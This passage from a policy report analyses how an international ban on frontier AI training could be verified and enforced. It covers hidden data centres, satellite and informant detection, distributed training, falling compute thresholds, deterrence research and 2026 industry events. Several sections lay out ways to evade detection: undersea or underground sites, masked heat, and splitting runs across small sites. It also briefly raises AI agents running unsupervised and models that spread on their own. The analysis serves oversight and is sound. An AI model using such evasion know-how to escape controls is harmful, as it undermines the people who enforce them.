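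The owner can hide a data centre in several ways. Generating electricity on site keeps its power use out of the utility's records, and this may soon look normal because some policies encourage data centres to bring their own power. Disconnecting the training network from the internet removes outside traffic, such as dataset downloads, that spies might notice. A state can also ban flights over the site. And 10,000 chips could go inside a working factory that already has cooling towers and a large electricity bill, so satellite images would show nothing new.

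Hiding ten times as many chips would probably take a special site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a sea-floor site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible and might be impossible to detect once it was running. The risk of detection would be much higher during construction, because satellites with radar or ordinary cameras could watch the shipyards and the few vessels that lay undersea cables. Repairs would expose the site again.

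A mine or excavated cavern would be easier to maintain than an underwater site, and the owner could pass off the construction as mining or civil engineering. According to the study, underground sites would probably be easier to detect than underwater ones after completion, but cheating would be much harder on the sea floor overall. An underground site with 100,000 H100s would still have to release 100 MW of heat. Infrared images might show where the heat came out, unless the owner spread it through a river or mixed it with heat from a power station.

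Sensors on the ground can also detect noise, radio emissions from the computers, or vibrations from fans and compressors. The sensors have to be close to the site, so they help to confirm a suspicion but are no use for searching a country. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the owner could dampen the vibrations. They consider concealment in general under-investigated, so their range of 10,000 to 100,000 is closer to an informed judgement than a measurement.

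A violator could also hide chips inside a known data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking declared sites for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared clusters. Inspectors could compare the building plans with the rooms they find and trace the power and cooling lines to see whether any lead somewhere unexpected.

### Records, informants and spies

Purchases can reveal a data centre that looks ordinary from above. Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes using the suppliers' public statements and private records. Customs data could show imports of these components, and tax records could reveal a private company that deducted the equipment. But a secret government project would not file a tax return, and its officials could tell domestic suppliers to keep quiet.

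Anyone hiding a data centre would find it harder to keep people quiet than to falsify records. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and note that both have strong precedent. Informants could include employees, contractors and local residents. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends secure channels, some of them anonymous, for reporting secret projects. These would matter most in countries where people could go to prison for talking to foreigners.

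The forum post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that a secret project is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. Suppose each person has a 0.5% chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of exposure within the year is then 22% with 50 people and 92% with 500. The 0.5% is only an illustration, and a security service would choose loyal people and watch them closely. But building a site with 100,000 chips would involve many contractors and suppliers, while a few dozen people might be able to run one with 1,000. Informants are therefore also less useful against small sites, although their usefulness has no sharp cutoff like the one for cooling towers.

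Intelligence agencies could also look for a hidden data centre by tracking researchers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes identifying the people and organisations most likely to do forbidden work, then using informants and intercepted communications to follow them. Since the top AI companies have only about 5,000 researchers, an agency could notice if several dozen of them stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town. Officials could run sting operations, in which an agent pretends to recruit for a secret project or tries to rent chips for one. The stings would catch some people willing to help and leave others unsure whether an offer was genuine.

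Intelligence agencies have looked for secret weapons programmes in similar ways, but AI research leaves fewer traces. Its only inputs that are physically conspicuous are chips and data centres, and the research needs relatively few chips. Agencies can also conclude that a hidden programme exists when it does not. Before the 2003 invasion, American and British intelligence concluded that Iraq had hidden weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors never found any. A similar mistake would be especially dangerous under an agreement that permits military strikes on suspected data centres.

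### Estimates of the chance of discovery

Very few people have estimated how likely a secret AI project is to stay secret. The most detailed attempt comes from AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. A supplement on covert projects, which a reader quotes in the discussion of the plan, assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement. It estimates with 80% confidence that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

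That would be about 20,000 to 280,000 of today's 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports a similar estimate from the same group, that all but 1.5% of existing chips could be traced. Both are estimates of how many chips China could divert before the agreement began. They are much less useful for judging how long China could use those chips before somebody noticed.

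The scenario gives a covert project a less than 10% chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough to succeed, according to a passage that another reader quotes on the AI Futures Project's blog. This is encouraging about the overall danger, but the figure combines two chances and doesn't show how likely detection is. A project would have a 9% chance of success if it had a 30% chance of staying secret and a 30% chance of progressing fast enough, or if those chances were 90% and 10%. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

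Such an estimate would be more useful to inspectors if it gave the chance of discovery per year, because some violations take far longer than others.

### What could a hidden site train in a year?

At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP per year. The table uses this rate and the number of chips at each site to show how long the site would need to reach the compute limits in the proposed bans.

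| H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time to 10^24 (Scher and colleagues) | Time to 10^25 (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Time to 10^27 (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

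A violator would need about 79,000 chips running to pass 10^27 FLOP within a year. Satellites would have a good chance of finding a site that large unless its owner took great trouble to hide it. Passing 10^25 FLOP in the same time would take only 790 chips, and passing 10^24 would take 79, which would fit in the container. Methods that depend on cooling or electricity use could not reliably find either of these smaller sites. The MIRI draft sets an even lower limit for post-training, 10^23 FLOP. A violator could reach that in a month with 100 chips by post-training an old model whose weights are already public.

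A search for hidden data centres can therefore help enforce a ban at 10^27 FLOP, but it does little to enforce one at 10^24 FLOP, except by catching violators who use far more chips than they need. If a dangerous system takes 10^27 FLOP to train, a search could still protect the safety margin that the lower limit is meant to provide.

Time helps the inspectors most against medium-sized sites. Suppose they have a 20% chance of finding any given site each year. A site with 10,000 chips would take eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and they would have an 83% chance of finding it before then. A site with 100,000 chips would take 9.5 months, which reduces their chance to 16%. The real chance should be higher for the larger site because it is easier to see, but inspectors would have to find it during construction or soon afterwards.

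### Training spread over many sites

A violator could also split a large training run among sites that are each too small to recognise. Scher and Thiergart expect secret violators to do this, and warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run. Each site would draw about 5 MW, half the level at which satellites are known to be able to detect data centres.

Conventional training works poorly across separate sites because the chips must share their results at every step. Suppose a step takes 10 seconds to compute and produces 10 gigabytes of updates. Sending them over an internet connection of one gigabit per second takes 80 seconds, so the chips would be idle for eight-ninths of the time. Distributed training avoids most of this delay. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for many steps. The sites then exchange their changes, average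 them, and continue from the same combined model. If they do this every 500 steps, the chips wait 80 seconds after every 5,000 seconds of computation, so they are idle less than 2% of the time.

Bigger models are harder to train this way. The updates for a model with a trillion weights might be 1,000 gigabytes, at one byte per weight. Sending them over the same connection would take more than two hours, longer than the 83 minutes of computation between exchanges. The violator could rent a faster line or exchange updates less often. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them then loses some of what each has learned, so the run needs more computation to produce an equally good model, on top of any time the chips spend waiting.

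The loss of efficiency depends on the model and the connections, but even a heavy loss would not make the method impractical for a state. If half the computation were wasted, passing 10^27 FLOP in a year would take about 160,000 chips instead of 79,000. The violator would need 32 sites with 5,000 chips each, or 160 sites with 1,000.

More sites mean more people, more purchases and more chances of an accidental discovery. If inspectors had a 5% chance of finding each of the 32 sites in a year, they would have an 81% chance of finding at least one. The 160 smaller sites might each be harder to find, but even a 1% chance for each would give inspectors an 80% chance of finding at least one. A single hidden site can stay off the internet, but the sites in a distributed run would have to exchange large files on a regular schedule for months. Encryption would hide the files' contents but not their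 size or destination. Investigators who seized one site could follow its connections to the rest.

The violator also has to get the chips. A state could plausibly collect 160,000 before an agreement began, since that is about a quarter of the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China through 2025. Afterwards, it would have to take them from monitored facilities or from the factories, and dividing them among 160 buildings would not hide the gap in the register.

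## How long until a forbidden training run is too small to catch?

Passing 10^27 FLOP within a year takes about 79,000 H100s. A model that needs that much computation today will need less next year, because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train. A site with 10,000 H100s could train the same model within a year after about two years of progress at the slowest rate in the published range, or six months at the fastest. Satellites can't reliably detect sites smaller than that, so a moratorium that lasted for years would have to slow research on training efficiency as well as control chips.

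### Why a fixed limit loses force

Better algorithms are the main reason forbidden training runs can get smaller. "Algorithms" here covers most of the recipe for a model, including its internal structure and the way training adjusts its weights. If a new recipe gets the same result with a third of the computation, a developer has to hide only 26,000 chips instead of 79,000.

Suppose a capability needs C₀ FLOP today, and the amount it needs shrinks by a factor of g each year. After t years it needs:

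C(t) = C₀/gᵗ

A fall from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP, a factor of 1,000, takes t = ln 1,000 ÷ ln g years. At g = 3, this is 6.9 ÷ 1.1, or about 6.3 years. The table repeats the calculation for faster rates and other run sizes. Its last column shows when 16 chips, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, could complete the training run in a year.

| Yearly gain (g) | Fits in a year on 10,000 H100s | Fits in a year on 1,000 H100s | Needs only 10^24 FLOP | Fits in a year on 16 H100s |
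|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 years | 4.0 years | 6.3 years | 7.7 years |
| 6 | 1.2 years | 2.4 years | 3.9 years | 4.7 years |
| 16 | 0.7 years | 1.6 years | 2.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 60 | 0.5 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 2.1 years |

Each rate is the factor by which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls each year. *The Closing Window* takes a range of 3 to 60 from earlier research, and Scher and colleagues use 3. The rates of 6 and 16 are values in between, included only to show how much the result depends on the rate.

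The estimates may differ partly because researchers compare different things. A company repeating others' work can copy their published methods, so the computing power it needs should fall faster than the computing power needed to reach a new capability for the first time. A violator trying to match an existing model would then benefit from a rate near the top of the range, but one trying to build the first superintelligence might not. All these estimates also cover years when research was legal and well funded.

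Better chips let a training run fit in a smaller building, even though the run needs the same number of FLOP. If new chips did twice as much computation per watt, a 10-megawatt site could hold 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000, with the same cooling towers. This is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research on more efficient chips.

Ordinary computers could eventually offer a way around chip controls too. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that a government taking this route would have to enlist 5 to 10% of the world's computers, and couldn't do it secretly. After three years at g = 3, the same project would take only 0.2 to 0.4% of them. According to the post, the *Plan A* scenario proposes that if production of consumer hardware heads towards about twice its current level, governments could issue a limited number of tradable permits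 or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI.

Existing models also reduce the compute needed to train new ones. Through a method called distillation, a developer can train a model on a better model's answers, giving it some of the better model's ability without repeating that model's training. Models can also do part of the research. *The Closing Window* warns that a model able to automate AI research could improve algorithms rapidly through inference alone. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. If such a model existed before the moratorium began, g could rise during the pause even if every large training run stopped.

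### Which violation matters?

The hardwired pause, which would replace today's chips with ones that can only run models, is aimed at training runs beyond today's frontier. By Fithian's estimate, GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips and at least 4 × 10^26 FLOP. A substantially larger run would need several hundred thousand chips, which would be very hard to hide. Smaller runs may escape notice, but the plan's designers accept this because they don't think a small model is the danger.

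MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is 400 times lower than that estimate. A violator could exceed it in 100 days with about 290 chips, so inspectors would miss some violations. Scher and colleagues still say their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. They say more capable models or new development methods would make the agreement less effective, and they set the limit low to allow for this.

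Both sides could be right about enforcement, because one is describing frontier-sized runs, which are easy to catch, and the other is describing runs just above MIRI's limit, which are hard to catch. They disagree about how long dangerous runs will stay large. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year (g = 3), a capability that takes 4 × 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about five and a half years. At g = 60, that drop would take about 18 months.

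This is a serious problem for the claim that the hardwired pause could last ten years. Suppose a dangerous system initially takes 10^29 FLOP to train, 250 times the estimate for Astra. After ten years at g = 3, the same system would take 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which 134 H100s could complete in a year. The run would stay too large for a site with 10,000 H100s throughout the decade only if g stayed below about 1.9, or below about 1.2 if the system initially took 10^27 FLOP.

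The planners' partial answer is that by the end of the decade, owners would have retired most of the chips that can train a model, and factories would have stopped making them. A violator might need only 134 chips, but they would be old, illegal and hard to replace. This is a good answer for registered chips, but a weaker one for the million or so that may be missing from the register, since a violator might need only 134 of those to still work.

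Legal training runs under MIRI's limit would also produce more capable models over time. At g = 3, a developer who stayed just below 10^24 FLOP could match today's 10^27 FLOP models after 6.3 years. To prevent this, the authorities would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually the 16-chip exemption too. *The Closing Window* predicts that limits on computation would become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

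### Can governments restrict the research?

The MIRI draft restricts research as well as computation. Without the research limits, better data and algorithms would keep improving the models that stay within the cap, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft, examines how governments could verify compliance with those limits.

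Much of the research needs very little hardware. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The study found that developers had worked out about half of these innovations with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s can do that much computation in less than four days. The MIRI draft requires no permission for a run of that size and leaves a cluster of 16 H100s unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

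Many ideas that work well in a small test fail in a large model, though, and some of the most important innovations help much more at large scale. So a secret research group would eventually want a bigger computer, and the biggest ones would all be in monitored facilities. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs there, perhaps automatically, and reject any new method that could advance frontier AI. Anyone who discovered a better algorithm in secret could then use it only on hidden chips.

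This is one of 28 mechanisms that Scher lists. For declared organisations, he favours software that reads all their code and reports only suspected violations, so that inspectors don't learn other secrets. Laboratories could also submit their research plans for review in advance. Forbidden work would then go ahead only if the reviewers approved it by mistake or someone deliberately avoided the process. It would be cheaper to have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research was under way, but Scher thinks this would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

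He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because reviewing code in declared laboratories would not reveal them. There are also more people to watch than the 5,000 at the top AI companies. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers in total are relevant to frontier AI.

#### How much would a research ban slow progress?

Scher guesses that making frontier AI research a crime would reduce it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced. It is the only available estimate of how a ban would affect research effort.

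The speed of progress would probably fall by a smaller proportion than effort, because research tends to have diminishing returns. The economist Li Gan assumes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that the speed of progress rises with the square root of the computing power spent on research. If the same rule applied to effort in general, a tenth of the effort would leave 32% of the speed, and a hundredth would leave 10%. The table applies this rule to both ends of the range for g and shows whether a dangerous run would remain, for ten years, too large for 10,000 H100s to complete in one year.

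| g before the ban | Research effort left | g under the ban | Lasts ten years if the dangerous size is 10^27 FLOP? | Lasts ten years if it is 10^29 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 1.4 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1% | 1.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 60 | 10% | 3.7 | No | No |
| 60 | 1% | 1.5 | No | Yes |

So a ten-year pause is possible on some of these assumptions, but only if most people obey a research ban. The square-root rule may be too pessimistic. If progress were proportional to effort, cutting effort to a tenth would reduce g from 3 to 1.1, or from 60 to 1.5.

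The table would be far too optimistic if AI systems could do AI research. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project could copy these systems instead of recruiting scarce experts, and inspectors would find them much harder to track than people. But monitoring them intensively would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring researchers.

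Governments could try to stop developers from building such systems. Scher suggests that an agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a new model's training data and require a low score on tests of AI research. For existing models, AI Frontiers proposes that inspectors audit the largest computing jobs and limit how long AI agents can work without supervision. They could also prevent the agents from starting training runs. But these rules work only where inspectors have access, and a violator with a stolen model and a few hidden chips would ignore them.

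### Setting the limit by breakout time

A September 2026 proposal bases its limit on AI on how long inspectors need to catch a violator. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least one year away from having a bomb. The proposal would set the permitted level of AI low enough that, it estimates, a skilled and well-funded team would need at least two to three years to build an AI that can improve itself without human help or one that enables attacks with biological weapons. The aim is for this breakout time to be at least one year in practice, even if the estimate is far too long.

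The comparison with uranium is imperfect because a more capable AI model speeds up work on the next one, whereas having half the enriched uranium for a bomb doesn't help anyone enrich the other half. Progress toward a dangerous model could therefore be much faster near the end. Even if a model permitted under the limit is harmless in itself, it might leave too little time to stop someone who starts from it.

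Governments could lengthen breakout time by permitting only weaker models or by allowing each owner fewer chips. In the proposal's example, permitting GPT-6 might leave about as much time as permitting a weaker model, Fable 5.0, with twice as many chips per owner. The limit would also change with events, so if someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authorities might withdraw the most capable permitted model.

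The author thinks fully self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace. The proposal therefore calls for destroying the weights of some existing models, including at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Deletion could not take the world back further than the best model whose weights are already public, which the proposal places six to eight months behind the frontier. Adding those months gives a breakout time of 18 to 32 months, so even perfect deletion might fall short of the two-year minimum. Tighter chip limits would then have to make up the difference.

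A government that deleted every copy of a model would also have no way to prove it to a rival. *The Closing Window* explains that ordinary training puts copies of a model on many chips and saves many intermediate versions. The weights of the best public models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Deletion would stop a company from selling access to the model, but other countries would have to plan for the possibility that a secret copy remained.

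*The Closing Window* concludes that never training dangerous models would be far less burdensome than containing them. Peter Barnett, its author, identifies fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and classifies them by how easily they could be reversed. He considers five almost impossible to reverse. Two are changes in knowledge, better algorithms and entirely new approaches to AI. The other three are the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can spread and survive on its own. Failures in monitoring known chips are easier to reverse, because inspectors could switch the chips off while engineers fixed the problem.

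Barnett also warns that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance. This weakens the breakout-time proposal, because authorities would have to estimate how long an unknown team would take to build something nobody has built. Compliance with a FLOP limit is much easier to check. Breakout time is more useful for deciding where to set that limit and how fast inspections have to be.

Governments could take some precautions before agreeing to any ban. Barnett recommends that new chips work only while they can prove their location, and that small customers rent chips from large data centres rather than buy them. He also wants developers to report advances in their models' ability to do AI research. These measures would cost relatively little today but would be much harder to introduce after millions more chips had spread around the world.

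### Chips that accumulate during a pause

A ban on training would not stop factories from making chips. The computing power of the chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold per year. If this continued through a three-year pause, the world would have about 16 times as much computing power at the end, and a training run that takes five months today might take ten days. Critics argue that a pause would therefore lead to a sudden burst of development. The factor of 16 is probably too high, because companies that couldn't train new models would have less reason to buy chips. But they would still want many chips for inference, and could switch those to training when the ban ended.

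*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that the extra chips need not speed up development if regulators also control how laboratories use them. In the paper's model, computing power doubles every six months, and a laboratory normally uses half of it to make models more capable. A laboratory that started a year late would have four times as much computing power, so it could match the normal pace with an eighth of it and use the rest for safety research or customers. If it still used half for making models more capable, that work would have four times the usual computing power and, under the square-root rule, would progress twice as fast.

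The accumulated chips would also help a cheater during the pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, one of the two rival countries is six months behind the other when both stop developing more capable models. If the follower resumed in secret, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. This is longer than its original lag because most of its progress had come from copying the leader, and it would have less to copy as the gap closed.

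Both countries keep adding chips, so a project that starts later goes faster. After a year of pause, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries would not have changed. Inspectors have to find the project within this window. If they make m discoveries per month on average and the window is w months long, their chance of finding it in time is:

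1 − e^(−mw)

With the payoffs Gan assumes, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, so mw, the number of discoveries per month multiplied by the length of the window in months, has to be at least 0.383. If the window halves, inspectors have to make discoveries twice as fast. But each country is willing to pay for only about 0.056 discoveries per month, or one every 18 months. At that rate, the window has to be at least 6.9 months long. After 18.9 months of pause, it becomes shorter than this, and cooperation costs more than it is worth.

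How long cooperation lasts depends heavily on the inputs. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after discovering a violation, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5. From the beginning, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement would fail immediately at the assumed monitoring cost.

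Gan says these numbers are illustrations, and some are probably too pessimistic. He assumes computing power doubles every six months, but growth of 2.5-fold per year means it doubles about every nine. He also treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive, although in his baseline the leader restarts when the 36-month pause ends and is still the first to build an AI that surpasses top human experts. But the model leaves out secret improvements in algorithms during the pause, which would shorten the window. The model gives good reason to expect that a pause will become harder to maintain, but it can't reliably predict when the pause would collapse.

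The most direct remedy is to stop chips from accumulating. Barnett and colleagues suggest that inspectors could limit chip factories' output, allow only authorised designs, or verify that a factory had shut down. Closing factories would be expensive because it would also end the supply of new chips for inference. The hardwired pause would avoid much of this cost because factories would keep making inference-only chips.

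Governments would also have to decide how the pause ends. Finke warns that developers who expect the ban to expire on a fixed date could spend the final years preparing for a race. He proposes setting an initial period for the ban and creating an organisation at the start to work out the conditions for safe development. Governments would then raise the compute limit in steps as those conditions were met. After a long hardwired pause, the first steps would be slow in any case, because factories would have to resume making chips that can train models.

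## Whom would a legal ban deter?

A legal ban would probably stop the large AI companies, which can't train a frontier model without help from many other firms. It would be a much weaker deterrent to someone who needs only a few hundred chips and no outside money. The large companies are more likely to get caught, and they would lose more before anyone took them to court.

### Gain, risk and punishment

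The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay he first published in 1968. He assumes that people break the law when they expect more from it than from anything else they could do with their time and money. Offenders don't need unusual motives, only different costs and benefits. Becker writes the value that someone expects from an offence as:

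EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment converted into money, and U is the value the offender puts on an outcome. Someone who is neutral about risk, and so cares only about the average result, violates the law when G > p·f, where G is the gain compared with the best legal alternative.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion would lose everything if convicted. If it expected to gain $200 billion from a forbidden model, a 20% chance of conviction would be just enough to deter it. If it expected to gain $10 trillion, no punishment would be enough, because even certain conviction would cost it only a tenth of the gain.

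This assumes that the violator keeps the gain after conviction. Inspectors who stopped the training run in time would take the gain away as well, so the company would violate only when (1 − p)·G > p·f. A 17% chance of getting caught would then deter the company that expected $200 billion, and a 91% chance would deter the one that expected $10 trillion. The amounts are invented, but the gain from superintelligence could plausibly exceed anything a court can take from a company. Inspectors therefore have to interrupt the run before it succeeds. (An executive who thought superintelligence might kill everyone would put the gain much lower.)

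### Catching violators or punishing them harder

Under Becker's formula, a government can halve the chance of conviction, double the punishment and deter violators who are neutral about risk just as well, while spending less on police and courts. A moratorium run on this principle would have few inspectors and very harsh penalties. But a company can't lose more than it has, and harsher penalties often don't work.

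In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes from several decades of research that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. Young people in Florida did not offend noticeably less when they turned 18 and faced the adult courts. California's law imposing 25 years or more for a third serious offence did lower arrests by about 20% among people who already had two, but the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. By contrast, the threat of a short jail term was very effective at getting people to pay overdue court fines when it was nearly certain to be carried out.

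Nagin thinks one reason is that much of the punishment comes with the arrest. Friends and family disapprove, and the offender may lose a job, whatever the court decides later. An AI company would face something similar if inspectors announced they had found an illegal training run, since customers and investors would react before a verdict.

Most of this research is about individuals, and companies may weigh penalties more dispassionately. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* gave hypothetical choices to environmental managers at businesses regulated under the US Clean Water Act. The managers responded equally to larger fines and more likely ones, as Becker's model predicts for someone who is risk-neutral.

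It is unclear how well the law deters companies in general. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that evaluates crime-prevention measures, rates strategies to deter corporate crime as ineffective. It relies on a 2014 review that found no significant effect on companies from laws (five studies), regulatory policies (18 studies) or punitive sanctions (10 studies). But these studies compared different cases at a single time, which can hide a real effect because governments may enforce the law hardest where companies break it most. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2016) combined 58 studies and found a consistent deterrent effect only when authorities used several measures together. A moratorium with a chip registry, resident inspectors and criminal penalties would combine measures in this way.

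Deterrence depends on how likely violators are to be caught, which is another reason to set a high compute limit. Inspectors have a good chance of finding a run of 10^27 FLOP and a poor chance of finding one of 10^24, so the same penalty would deter the larger violation much better.

### Why companies would stop before any prosecution

A company planning a frontier training run needs other people's cooperation long before it breaks the law. It has to raise billions of dollars, order chips or rent them from a cloud company, and secure electricity. A ban would give its suppliers and investors reasons to refuse. A cloud company that knowingly hosted the run could lose access to new chips. Investors could lose everything they had put in, and insurers generally won't cover losses from deliberate crimes. Customers would not want to build products on a model that the authorities might seize.

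An illegal project on the scale of GPT-6 Astra would also need hundreds of staff to keep quiet about a serious crime. Any of them could report it, and many could easily find legal work elsewhere.

In June 2026, the US government unintentionally tested how quickly a leading developer would obey an order it disagreed with. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company had to disable both models for every customer. Anthropic, which had not been charged with anything, said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and it disputed what it understood the grounds to be. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's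 Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls at the end of June and that access began returning on 1 July.

The order also affected Anthropic's customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. It advises companies to search their software for connections to the two models and consider disabling them. A ban would likewise lead many corporate lawyers to check companies for violations.

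Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to stay on good terms with regulators. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) says the company had filed a confidential draft for a stock-market listing on 1 June, and relays a report that it had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. A company with bills that large can't operate for long without investors and customers.

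But switching off a public service is easier to observe than stopping a training run, and Anthropic could hope to get its models back within weeks. The company had also filed two lawsuits when the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk in March, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the label. Large developers would probably challenge a moratorium in court too. If governments imposed it through a hasty order instead of clear legislation, a court might suspend it for months, and training could legally continue.

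### Fear, duty and the behaviour of rivals

Companies also obey laws for reasons other than fear. *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) reports a telephone survey of 233 US firms about eight heavy penalties for pollution. Each firm surveyed was in the same industry as one of the offenders. Only 42% recognised the case from their own industry, but 89% could recall some penalty against another firm, and 63% said they had taken some action after hearing about such cases.

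Most of these firms already obeyed the law, so the news did little to frighten them. Thornton and colleagues conclude that it mainly reminded managers to check their own procedures and reassured them that compliance wasn't foolish. A firm that spends money on pollution controls wants to know that its competitors can't save money by ignoring the rules. These motives probably apply to AI companies too, but the percentages may not, because the survey relies on managers' own accounts and about 70% of the sites had fewer than 100 employees.

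Companies that obey a ban for different reasons would stop obeying under different conditions. A company that obeys out of fear will reconsider if inspections become rare. One that obeys because it respects the law may change its mind if the law seems illegitimate, or if the company has no say in how long the ban lasts. One that obeys because its rivals are bound too may stop as soon as it sees one of them cheat. All three look the same from the outside while they are obeying. Anthropic's response to the June order doesn't show which motive mattered most.

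Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls during the Second World War, thought that 20% of people would follow any regulation, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would comply as long as the authorities caught and punished the 5%. These figures were only his impression, but a moratorium would face the same danger. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, one that openly got away with a violation could persuade most of the others that restraint was pointless.

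#### Pledges made in 2026

AI companies had promised restraint without a law requiring it. Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that the company would no longer pause if it believed it wasn't ahead of its competitors, or if a rival had already released a similar model.

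Anthropic argued in its new policy that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The argument is convenient for Anthropic, which would lose a lot of money by pausing, but it could still be true. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with admitting the change openly, but argues that breaking promises others had relied on makes future coordination harder, both between laboratories and with governments.

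In July, many of the people who would be subject to a ban asked for help in making restraint mutual. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories from frontier AI companies when it appeared on 28 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. A day later it had more than 1,200 signatories. Experts told Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) that no company could credibly slow down alone, and that the companies wanted the same verified rules to apply to everyone at once.

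The letter does not endorse a moratorium. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause, only the option of one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He instead proposes legislation that would limit the speed of development. So AI companies might accept rules that bind everyone and still lobby hard against a moratorium.

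Amodei's company has since shown that a developer can sometimes hold back before its rivals do. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Anthropic probably loses revenue as a result. But a company can keep training a model that it doesn't release, so the pause is a much smaller sacrifice than the one Anthropic abandoned in February, and Anthropic could end the pause as easily as it started it.

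### The first gene-edited babies

A law can sometimes stop a practice even after one person has broken it. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose CCR5 gene he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with an edited genome was born in 2019. Chinese health regulations from 2003 already prohibited the practice, but they set no clear criminal penalty.

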